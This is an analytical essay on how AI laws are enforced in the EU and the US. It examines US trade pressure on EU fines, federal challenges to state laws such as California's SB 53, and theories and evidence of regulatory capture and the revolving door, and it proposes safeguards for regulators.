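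Industry had called for a wider pause, but the amendments left the duties for general-purpose models and the 10^25 presumption in place, and the AI Office received its enforcement powers on time. EU politicians did not use their easiest opportunity to spare frontier developers.

But the Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to do. Besides its new work on chatbots and very large platforms, it now shares responsibility for a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that the Commission has a complaint tool for systems within the AI Office's remit, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. The day the ban took effect, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification"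 apps under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

This task is important, and all the incentives above favour it. The victims are identifiable, the breach is easy to recognise, the public firmly supports the regulator, and the maximum percentage fine is more than twice that for a frontier developer's safety breach. A manager with a few spare lawyers would have good reasons to assign them to such cases, so work on the compute threshold could slow without anyone deciding that it should.

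### American pressure on the EU

The US government put unusually public pressure on EU digital enforcement in 2026. On 23 July it imposed a 10% tariff on the EU, as part of duties on about 60 countries. The Commission then fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. By 24 July President Trump had warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". He also raised the possibility of new tariffs and an investigation under Section 301, a US law against unfair trade practices, according to Gulf News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*.

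Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, described the Commission's approach as buying time through dialogue, according to insider.gr's *Η νέα στρατηγική των Βρυξελλών απέναντι στις απειλές για δασμούς*. As of August, the US had not formally opened the investigation, and it is unconfirmed whether it has since.

The threats continued in the autumn. On 22 October, the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) quoted a *Politico* report that the US would not lower its tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission had relayed this to EU governments the week before. On 19 October, the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned that European companies could face "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted their American competitors. He also asked whether the EU was using the DMA to take money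 from American firms, as CursDeGuvernare's *Ambasadorul SUA avertizează UE cu privire la ”represalii devastatoare* reports. A French minister had made this suspicion easier to voice in September by proposing that €4.6 billion in Google fines reduce member states' contributions to the EU budget.

The US also proposes tariffs for reasons other than digital rules. In late November it proposed maximum tariffs of 20% to 40% on 14 trading partners, including the EU, because of industrial overcapacity. It separately objected to a proposed EU tax on large digital companies, according to LB.ua's *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку для технологічних гігантів* (2026). All the threats described here concerned laws or taxes other than the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office had not fined anyone, so Washington had little to retaliate against. But most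 of the frontier companies the Office supervises are American, and its officials can see what happened after the Google fine.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state laws in court and proposed limiting federal funds for states with "onerous AI laws", according to CSIS. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026, eight days after California's SB 53 took effect.

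Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" that Washington would neither regulate AI nor let the states do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law; an executive order can't. In March the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives in June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A bill of this kind, if passed, could end enforcement of SB 53 before any court had ruled on a case.

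In the autumn the Justice Department merged the task force into a larger one. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The new task force took over the old one's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its main stated purpose is to pursue foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. It is unconfirmed whether either task force has challenged SB 53 in court.

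The federal campaign has not stopped the states so far. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, Illinois approved its own law, and California sued OpenAI. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm its chatbot allegedly did to children and adults, according to the Associated Press. Still, a state with a small legal budget might hesitate to pass a law that it would have to defend against the federal government, and there would be no record of that hesitation.

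The administration also changed the federal testing institute. The Biden administration had founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it, among other things, to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The institute thus got a dual mandate of its own. But it kept testing models, and in 2026 it signed agreements with three more developers. A change of name is therefore weak evidence of a change in the work. (The UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in the same year, and its testing did not stop either.)

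### Pressure to act sooner

Regulators also hear from people who want more enforcement. In a July 2026 letter, sent before the AI Office received its powers, researchers and civil society organisations asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Commissioner Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the group wanted this on record before the first decisions, so that it would not look like criticism after the fact. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks or loss of control merely because no accident had yet drawn attention to them.

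Her warning is a good answer to blame avoidance, which would lead a regulator to concentrate on the most recent accidents. After the summer's incidents, those were cyberattacks. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence", and American lawmakers proposed requiring developers to build in a way to shut their models down. In November, the groups that sued five AI companies asked for a halt to further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

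It is hard to tell how much these demands achieved. The AI Office sent its first formal requests within weeks of the letter, but it had been preparing for a year and might well have sent them anyway. The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were almost entirely about the incidents, so the incidents did more than the demands to prompt them. Campaigners can embarrass a regulator that fails to act, but unlike governments, they cannot impose tariffs.

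### Political direction and interference in cases

Elected governments are entitled to decide how strictly to regulate AI. Parliament and the member states adopted the Omnibus in public, it applies to every company, and voters can hold them responsible for it. The White House may also ask Congress to override state laws, even if critics think that unwise. Interference, by contrast, means changing a decision about a particular company for reasons unrelated to whether it broke the law, and it usually happens in private.

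The new US task force could be used to coordinate cases or to interfere in them for political reasons. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, federal prosecutors should, if the task force asks, tell it when they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. This can prevent two offices from working on the same case. It also gives political appointees advance notice of every case they ask about, including cases against companies the President favours. No such interference is publicly known.

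In one well-documented case, trade policy delayed an EU decision. The Commission had planned to fine Google on Monday, 1 September 2025, for abusing its power in online advertising. The EU was then waiting for the US to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15% (Insurance Journal, *Google Adtech Fine on Hold as EU Awaits Lower US Car Duties*, 2025). The weekend before, a senior US Justice Department official emailed her counterpart in Brussels to suggest a delay, and on the Monday Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič moved to suspend the fine, MLex reported. Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera's staff wanted to go ahead, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's team shelved the decision.

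Two days later, Šefčovič said that using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*). Formally he had a point, because the commissioners take such decisions together. But the objection was about trade, which was his own portfolio.

The Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September, as Macfarlanes' *Google adtech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement* recounts, so the documented effect is a four-day delay. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) reports that senior officials outside the competition team had also worried about the decision's severity, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone reduced the fine.

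The evidence since then is less direct. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that tariff threats had influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months. One official told the newspaper that the Commission avoided needless provocation, according to Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that such pressure kept it from opening cases and said it had no stock of shelved cases, according to the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ's *В ЕК заявили, что следят за законностью деятельности американских компаний* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because the Commission may open every case it should and still wait for a quiet week to act, impose a smaller fine or choose a milder measure.

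Fines have become smaller. DMA fines total about €1.6 billion, much less than the €4.1 billion Google alone has to pay in one older competition case, according to 24 часа's *Брюксел променя подхода си за регулиране на големите технологични компании*. Some observers see this as a loss of nerve. Others say the DMA is meant to change behaviour, and point to orders of July 2026 that made Google share search data and open Android to rival AI assistants. Those orders could cost Google more than a fine would, so smaller fines are poor evidence of political retreat.

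No AI Act decision is publicly known to have changed because of political pressure, which is unsurprising because the AI Office has made so few. A future fine would face the same political risk as Google's because the Commission also imposes fines under the AI Act. A trade commissioner could object on the morning of the decision, as Šefčovič did in Google's case.

The EU law professor Alberto Alemanno says that Trump's return had a "chilling effect" on the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office. He adds, in IEP Bocconi's November 2026 interview *Alberto Alemanno*, that the Republicans' losses in that month's midterm elections weakened the US administration and gave the EU an opportunity to enforce its rules fully. If he is right, enforcement against American developers should speed up in 2027. But the AI Office also expects its new staff that year, so faster enforcement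 could equally mean that a staff shortage, rather than political pressure, had been slowing it down.

Comparing companies at the same point in time avoids this problem. The AI Office supervises American and Chinese developers as well as Mistral, a French company that European politicians are keen to support. Suppose one developer from each country has failed to publish the required summary of its training data. If the Commission opens proceedings against the Chinese company and sends the other two another letter, a shortage of lawyers would not explain the difference.

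## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from weakness

If the Commission treated a French or American developer more gently than a Chinese one, the reason might be pressure from politicians or the company's own influence. Only the company's influence would be regulatory capture. People allege capture much more often than they prove it, partly because outsiders see both captured and weak regulators send letters and fine nobody.

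### Where the theory comes from

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They want subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products and fixed prices. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

Rules that benefit a few companies at the public's expense can survive in a democracy because their costs are spread thinly. Suppose a rule costs 40 million people one dollar a year each and brings five companies $6 million each. The country loses $10 million overall, but hardly anyone will study a bill to save a dollar, while each company can easily afford a lobbyist.

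Stigler's theory predicts that leading AI developers will ask for expensive rules to keep out smaller rivals. The laws on frontier AI show little sign of this, since their compute and revenue thresholds exempt small companies.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991) why capture depends on hidden information. In their model, a company knows its own costs, the legislature does not, and an agency sometimes finds out. The company gains if the agency keeps quiet, so it is willing to share some of that gain with the agency's officials. In simplified form, an official reports what she found if

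s ≥ k × R

where s is her reward for reporting, R is what the company gains from her silence, and k is the value to her of each dollar the company spends on winning her over. For a cash bribe, k would be close to 1. For a vague prospect of a job it would be much lower.

In the earlier example of a developer with $65 billion in revenue, releasing a model 30 days sooner brought in $267 million. Even if k were only 0.01, the official would need a reward of $2.7 million to report a failed safety test. No agency pays that. But an agency can reduce R by making sure that several people see each test result, so that one person's silence is worth little, and it can reduce k by restricting the jobs its staff may take afterwards. (The model leaves out honesty and professional pride, which fortunately stop most officials from selling anything.)

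In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak argued that regulators can be captured without payment, because they adopt an industry's views more readily when they see its people as part of their own group, admire their status or know them socially. An official influenced this way believes she is serving the public, so a search for bribes or job offers would not detect the influence.

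### What counts as proof

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for claims of capture. Anyone making such a claim should first state what the public interest required, in a form that others could dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, that the industry intended this shift, and that it did enough to cause a good part of it.

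An industry's satisfaction with a rule is therefore weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' views. The letter shows only what one lawyer expected, although scholars have long quoted it as evidence of capture.

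They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation or with an entirely new one, from weak capture, in which the industry has reduced the regulation's benefits but some remain. If capture is weak, repairing the regulator makes more sense than abolishing it. The distinction matters because companies that oppose regulation can also allege capture. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this tactic.

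### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), such as the claim that regulation would hand victory to China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence on academics through money and computing power in ten, and control of information in nine. The status of AI executives and influence through the media each came up in seven.

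Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The experts mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. None of the experts believed that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with finance.

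These interviews help identify which channels exist, but they can't measure how well each works. They also took place before any of the frontier laws applied.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. The most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of existing laws. Both are relevant to capture, but a company can break a copyright law without influencing any regulator. The articles also covered the final negotiations on the AI Act and three international summits, where lobbying is easier to find than in the daily work of an agency.

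*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. It examines 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American federal consultations about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

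This counts against the claim that companies capture agencies through public comments. It does not show that companies lack influence, because they may save their best arguments for private meetings, and an agency can follow a comment without footnotes. Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to public comments.

### The Code of Practice and European standards

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice is a better place to look for industry influence, since the Code gives practical meaning to the AI Act's vague safety duties. The Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had their own workshops with these experts, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak.

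Some changes to the text favored the industry. For example, the third draft, published in March 2025, made it optional for signatories to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which had previously been mandatory. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code and that the Code leaves developers considerable discretion.

The separate workshops have an innocent explanation. Developers have to carry out the Code's commitments, and they know which tests are practical. Because the Code is voluntary, the experts also needed the companies to sign it. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the final text still asked for more than at least one powerful company wanted.

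Records of meetings show how much access companies had but not what they achieved. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. Those meetings took place before work on the Code began, and the equivalent figure for the drafting period is unconfirmed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that digital companies spent €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier.

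Companies also help write the technical standards for high-risk AI systems. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the main European committee came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. Companies can afford to send an engineer to meetings for years, but few charities can. These standards do not apply to frontier models as such, so the committee's makeup is only indirect evidence about the compute threshold.

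By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the Code is a plausible case of weak capture. The companies clearly wanted lighter commitments and worked to get them. It is harder to show that their efforts caused a particular change, or that the change harmed the public. A shorter list of mandatory risks could help an understaffed AI Office concentrate on the worst ones.

### How the state laws became weaker

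California has a clearer record because anyone can compare the successive versions of SB 53. The industry had already won an important victory when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied on that year's AI bills, and OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in the state capital. Senator Wiener then started with a milder bill, SB 53, so the changes made to it in 2025 understate how far the industry moved the law.

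Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, traced those changes for the San Francisco Public Press.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Weaker |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Weaker |
| Theft of a model's parameters | Report if it could create a safety risk | Report only if someone is hurt or killed | Weaker |
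| Whistleblower protection | More people covered | Only employees in critical safety roles; no contractors | Weaker |
| Casualties that make an event catastrophic | 100 | 50 | Stronger |

The loss of the audits probably mattered more than the lower fine, though the fine has attracted a lot of attention. Even a $10 million fine would not have deterred the $65 billion company from releasing a model a week early, but audits would have made it more likely that someone discovered the breach.

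The audits also offer the best test of capture. The expert group that Newsom convened had recommended outside verification, so there is a public statement of what the public interest required. The legislature then removed the audit requirement, as the industry wanted, but there is no proof that the industry caused the removal.

Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener also talked to the trade group TechNet. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had proposed the individual edits and why, his staff said they could not answer. An Assembly committee later withheld its direct communications with Wiener under a legal exemption, according to the Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower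 Protections*.

The industry may have demanded the deletion, or Wiener may have offered it to avoid another veto. If he offered it, companies would still have influenced the law through their earlier campaign, but there would be no letter or meeting about the audits to prove it.

New York seemed at first to have resisted lobbying better. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that let officials read passages companies had redacted. By the end of the year, Governor Hochul had negotiated maximum fines down to a tenth of those in that version. Lobbyists who fail in a legislature can try again with the governor, so a study that covers only the legislative vote will miss part of their influence.

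Companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. The political group Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry's total spending on the 2026 elections is unconfirmed.

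This money can discourage legislators from sponsoring strict laws even if the targeted candidate wins, because few legislators want to face an expensive campaign. But the spending is also public and lawful, and it shows that the largest developers do not all want the same thing, so a theory that treats "the industry" as one actor will predict poorly when they disagree.

### Influence on enforcement

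There is much less evidence that AI companies have influenced how regulators apply the rules. The best example in the interviews by Wei and colleagues concerns an older law. One expert recalled that Facebook had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements, and that digital companies could break such rules for as long as ten years. The expert attributed this to enforcers who did not understand the technology and lacked the capacity to apply the rules to it. This explanation describes regulatory weakness rather than capture, even though Facebook benefited.

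New York's hiring law also suggests that a regulator can be passive without being captured, since no evidence has emerged that employers asked the city to neglect enforcement.

In the EU, the AI Office's informal dialogues give companies their most obvious opportunity to influence enforcement. Some developers avoided a formal letter in August 2026 because they were already in close contact with the Office. This was sensible regulation if they had used those talks to correct their mistakes, but closer to Kwak's cultural capture if they had merely become familiar and pleasant to deal with. Outsiders can't tell which it was, because the Office does not publish what the companies said or changed.

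Weakness can also lead to capture. Nolan McCarty argued in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, a chapter in the Carpenter and Moss volume, that when a subject is very complex, regulators depend on the industry for the knowledge they need. On this view, the AI Office's shortage of specialists is a cause of capture as well as an alternative explanation for what looks like capture. If so, hiring its own experts should lead the Office to disagree with developers more often, as well as finish its work faster.

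Companies can also ask politicians to put pressure on regulators. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly urged the US government to defend American technology companies against EU fines. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that American advocacy of deregulation has influenced the EU's priorities in applying the AI Act. If a company asks for a tariff threat and the Commission then drops a case, that is both political pressure and capture. The two still need different remedies, since a ban on officials taking industry jobs would not prevent tariff threats.

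### Moving between regulators and AI companies

People in AI policy often move between government and industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AISI. Wei and colleagues report that two experts independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have helped the company.

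Policy researchers also take jobs at AI companies. Ball argued in 2025 that a central government regulator would be poorly suited to frontier AI, partly for reasons of political economy, and proposed competing private bodies instead. By November 2026 he was working at OpenAI, according to the notes to a report by Ziosi and colleagues on which he had advised. He made the argument before he took the job, and it deserves an answer on its merits, but readers should know about the job.

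Studies of other regulators disagree about how the prospect of an industry job affects enforcement. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring, and the resulting patents were of lower quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

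Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on accounting fraud cases between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined private law firms had on average been tougher, as measured by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the chief executive was a defendant. This was probably because a strong record in court made them more attractive to employers. The researchers could not rule out leniency in some groups of lawyers.

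The results are compatible because the jobs differ. A patent applicant benefits directly from a generous examiner, whereas a law firm wants to hire someone who can win cases. Lawyers at the AI Office may therefore have good reason to be tough, since their next employer could well be a law firm. Its engineers' incentives are less clear. A developer might hire the evaluator who found a dangerous flaw in its model for that skill, or it might prefer one who had caused no trouble.

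A regulator can't simply refuse to hire from the industry. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, and someone who has can recognise an evasive answer that would satisfy a lawyer. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were also few credible experts without industry ties. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) counters that the companies supplying this expertise have their own interests. Both points are right, so a regulator should hire people from the industry and keep them away from cases about their former employers.

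### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for weak enforcement predict different behaviour, at least after a regulator has handled several cases. The table compares these predictions with the record up to early December 2026.

| Explanation | Prediction | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | Slowness towards all companies, worst in technical work, which eases after hiring | Fits so far: quick letters, no known evaluation | Fits poorly: the state sued without a testing laboratory |
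| Agency caution | Safe cases first; more action after a visible accident | Fits: specific questions followed the July break-ins | Fits partly: the suit followed an accident but is legally ambitious |
| Capture | Leniency towards influential companies, even in simple cases | No clear sign: OpenAI and Anthropic faced a second round of questions | Fits the drafting of SB 53 but not the suit against OpenAI |
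| Political pressure | Timing that follows elections, budgets or trade talks | Known for a Google fine, not for the AI Act | Federal opposition did not prevent the suit |
| Responsive regulation | Tougher steps when dialogue fails, milder ones when a company improves | Too early: sharper questions but no known binding measure | Fits: subpoenas, thin answers, then a suit |

California shows why the writing of a law and its enforcement should be judged separately. Companies very probably helped to weaken SB 53, yet the Attorney General sued one of the most powerful of them within a year of the law taking effect. The law's wording may even explain why he sued under older statutes. An industry can therefore limit a regulator through the legislature without having any influence over the regulator itself.

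Bonta has not sued Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and helped with its text. That would suggest favouritism only if Anthropic's conduct turned out to be similar to OpenAI's and the state still did nothing. Their known conduct differs, since Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed what it found, while Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding details.

Both a lack of capacity and a deliberate preference for dialogue would explain the EU's record well. The second round of questions went to two of the largest American developers, the opposite of what simple capture would predict. A better test of capture would be whether the Commission follows up on its copyright letters equally firmly with every company.

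Even then, a few cases would prove little. Suppose ten companies commit similar breaches, and five of them are major lobbyists. The Commission opens proceedings against three companies, none of them major lobbyists. If it had picked the three at random, the probability of this result would be

5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 ≈ 8%

With four such companies it would be about 2%. So it takes only a few companies for the pattern to look suspicious, provided the breaches are similar. Outsiders could judge that only if the AI Office published enough about each case, including the ones it drops.

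### Safeguards

Cooling-off rules limit the jobs officials can take after they leave. For two years after leaving, EU staff must report a new job to their institution, which can forbid it or attach conditions. Senior officials are banned for one year from lobbying former colleagues about their old work.

Some officials will accept lower pay to avoid limits on their later jobs. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied a US rule that restricts later jobs for federal employees whose salary exceeds a threshold. Salaries bunched just below the threshold. In the agencies with the most regulatory power, about a third of the regulators affected gave up around 5% of their potential pay to stay under it. This shows that a restriction tied to a number gives people a reason to stay just below it, much as a compute threshold does for AI developers.

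A strict ban would make it harder for the AI Office to recruit. An engineer would have good reason to refuse a one-year contract if she then couldn't work in her field for two years. The Office could instead bar former staff from contacting it on behalf of their new employers, and require current staff to leave any case involving a company as soon as they start discussing a job with it. These rules would protect individual cases without driving away most candidates, but they would do little to stop an official from being lenient to a whole industry in the hope of a job offer.

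Publishing contacts takes fewer resources. Since January 2025, all Commission managers, including heads of unit, have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The rule does not cover the specialists below them, who may spend much more time with developers. For legislation, a public list of proposed amendments and their sources would have resolved most of the questions about SB 53. Tran and colleagues could study comments to federal agencies only because most agencies have to post them. Some lobbyists would respond to publication by calling instead of writing, so officials should also keep a record of calls about a particular case.

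Ayres and Braithwaite, whose theory of responsive regulation favours trying persuasion first, recognised that regular friendly contact between regulators and companies makes capture easier. They proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue if the regulator fails to act. A company would then have to win over these groups as well as the regulator.

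Civil society groups have no formal right to complain about a model's developer under the AI Act or to seek a penalty under SB 53. Giving them full access would raise problems with trade secrets and dangerous test results, and some of the groups depend on money from AI companies or their investors. A right to a reasoned answer to a complaint within, say, three months would be a more modest step, and it would take far less of the AI Office's time than defending lawsuits.

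Decisions not to act are the hardest to check, because nobody announces them. American courts usually refuse to review them, following the Supreme Court's ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Under EU competition law, however, the Commission must give reasons when it rejects a formal complaint, and the complainant can challenge the rejection in court. EU lawmakers could add the same rule to the AI Act for complaints about models.

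An outside auditor could also examine a sample of closed files without waiting for a complaint. An article in ProMarket suggests scoring agency decisions against an agreed index of capture, but says that neither the measures nor enough unbiased auditors exist yet. The New York Comptroller worked without an index, reviewing the same 32 companies as the city and comparing the results. The European Court of Auditors, which published a review of the Commission's competition enforcement in 2020, could review the replies to the August letters in a similar way. It would need technical help to judge the safety answers, but its existing staff could check the copyright files if the AI Office had recorded why it closed each one.
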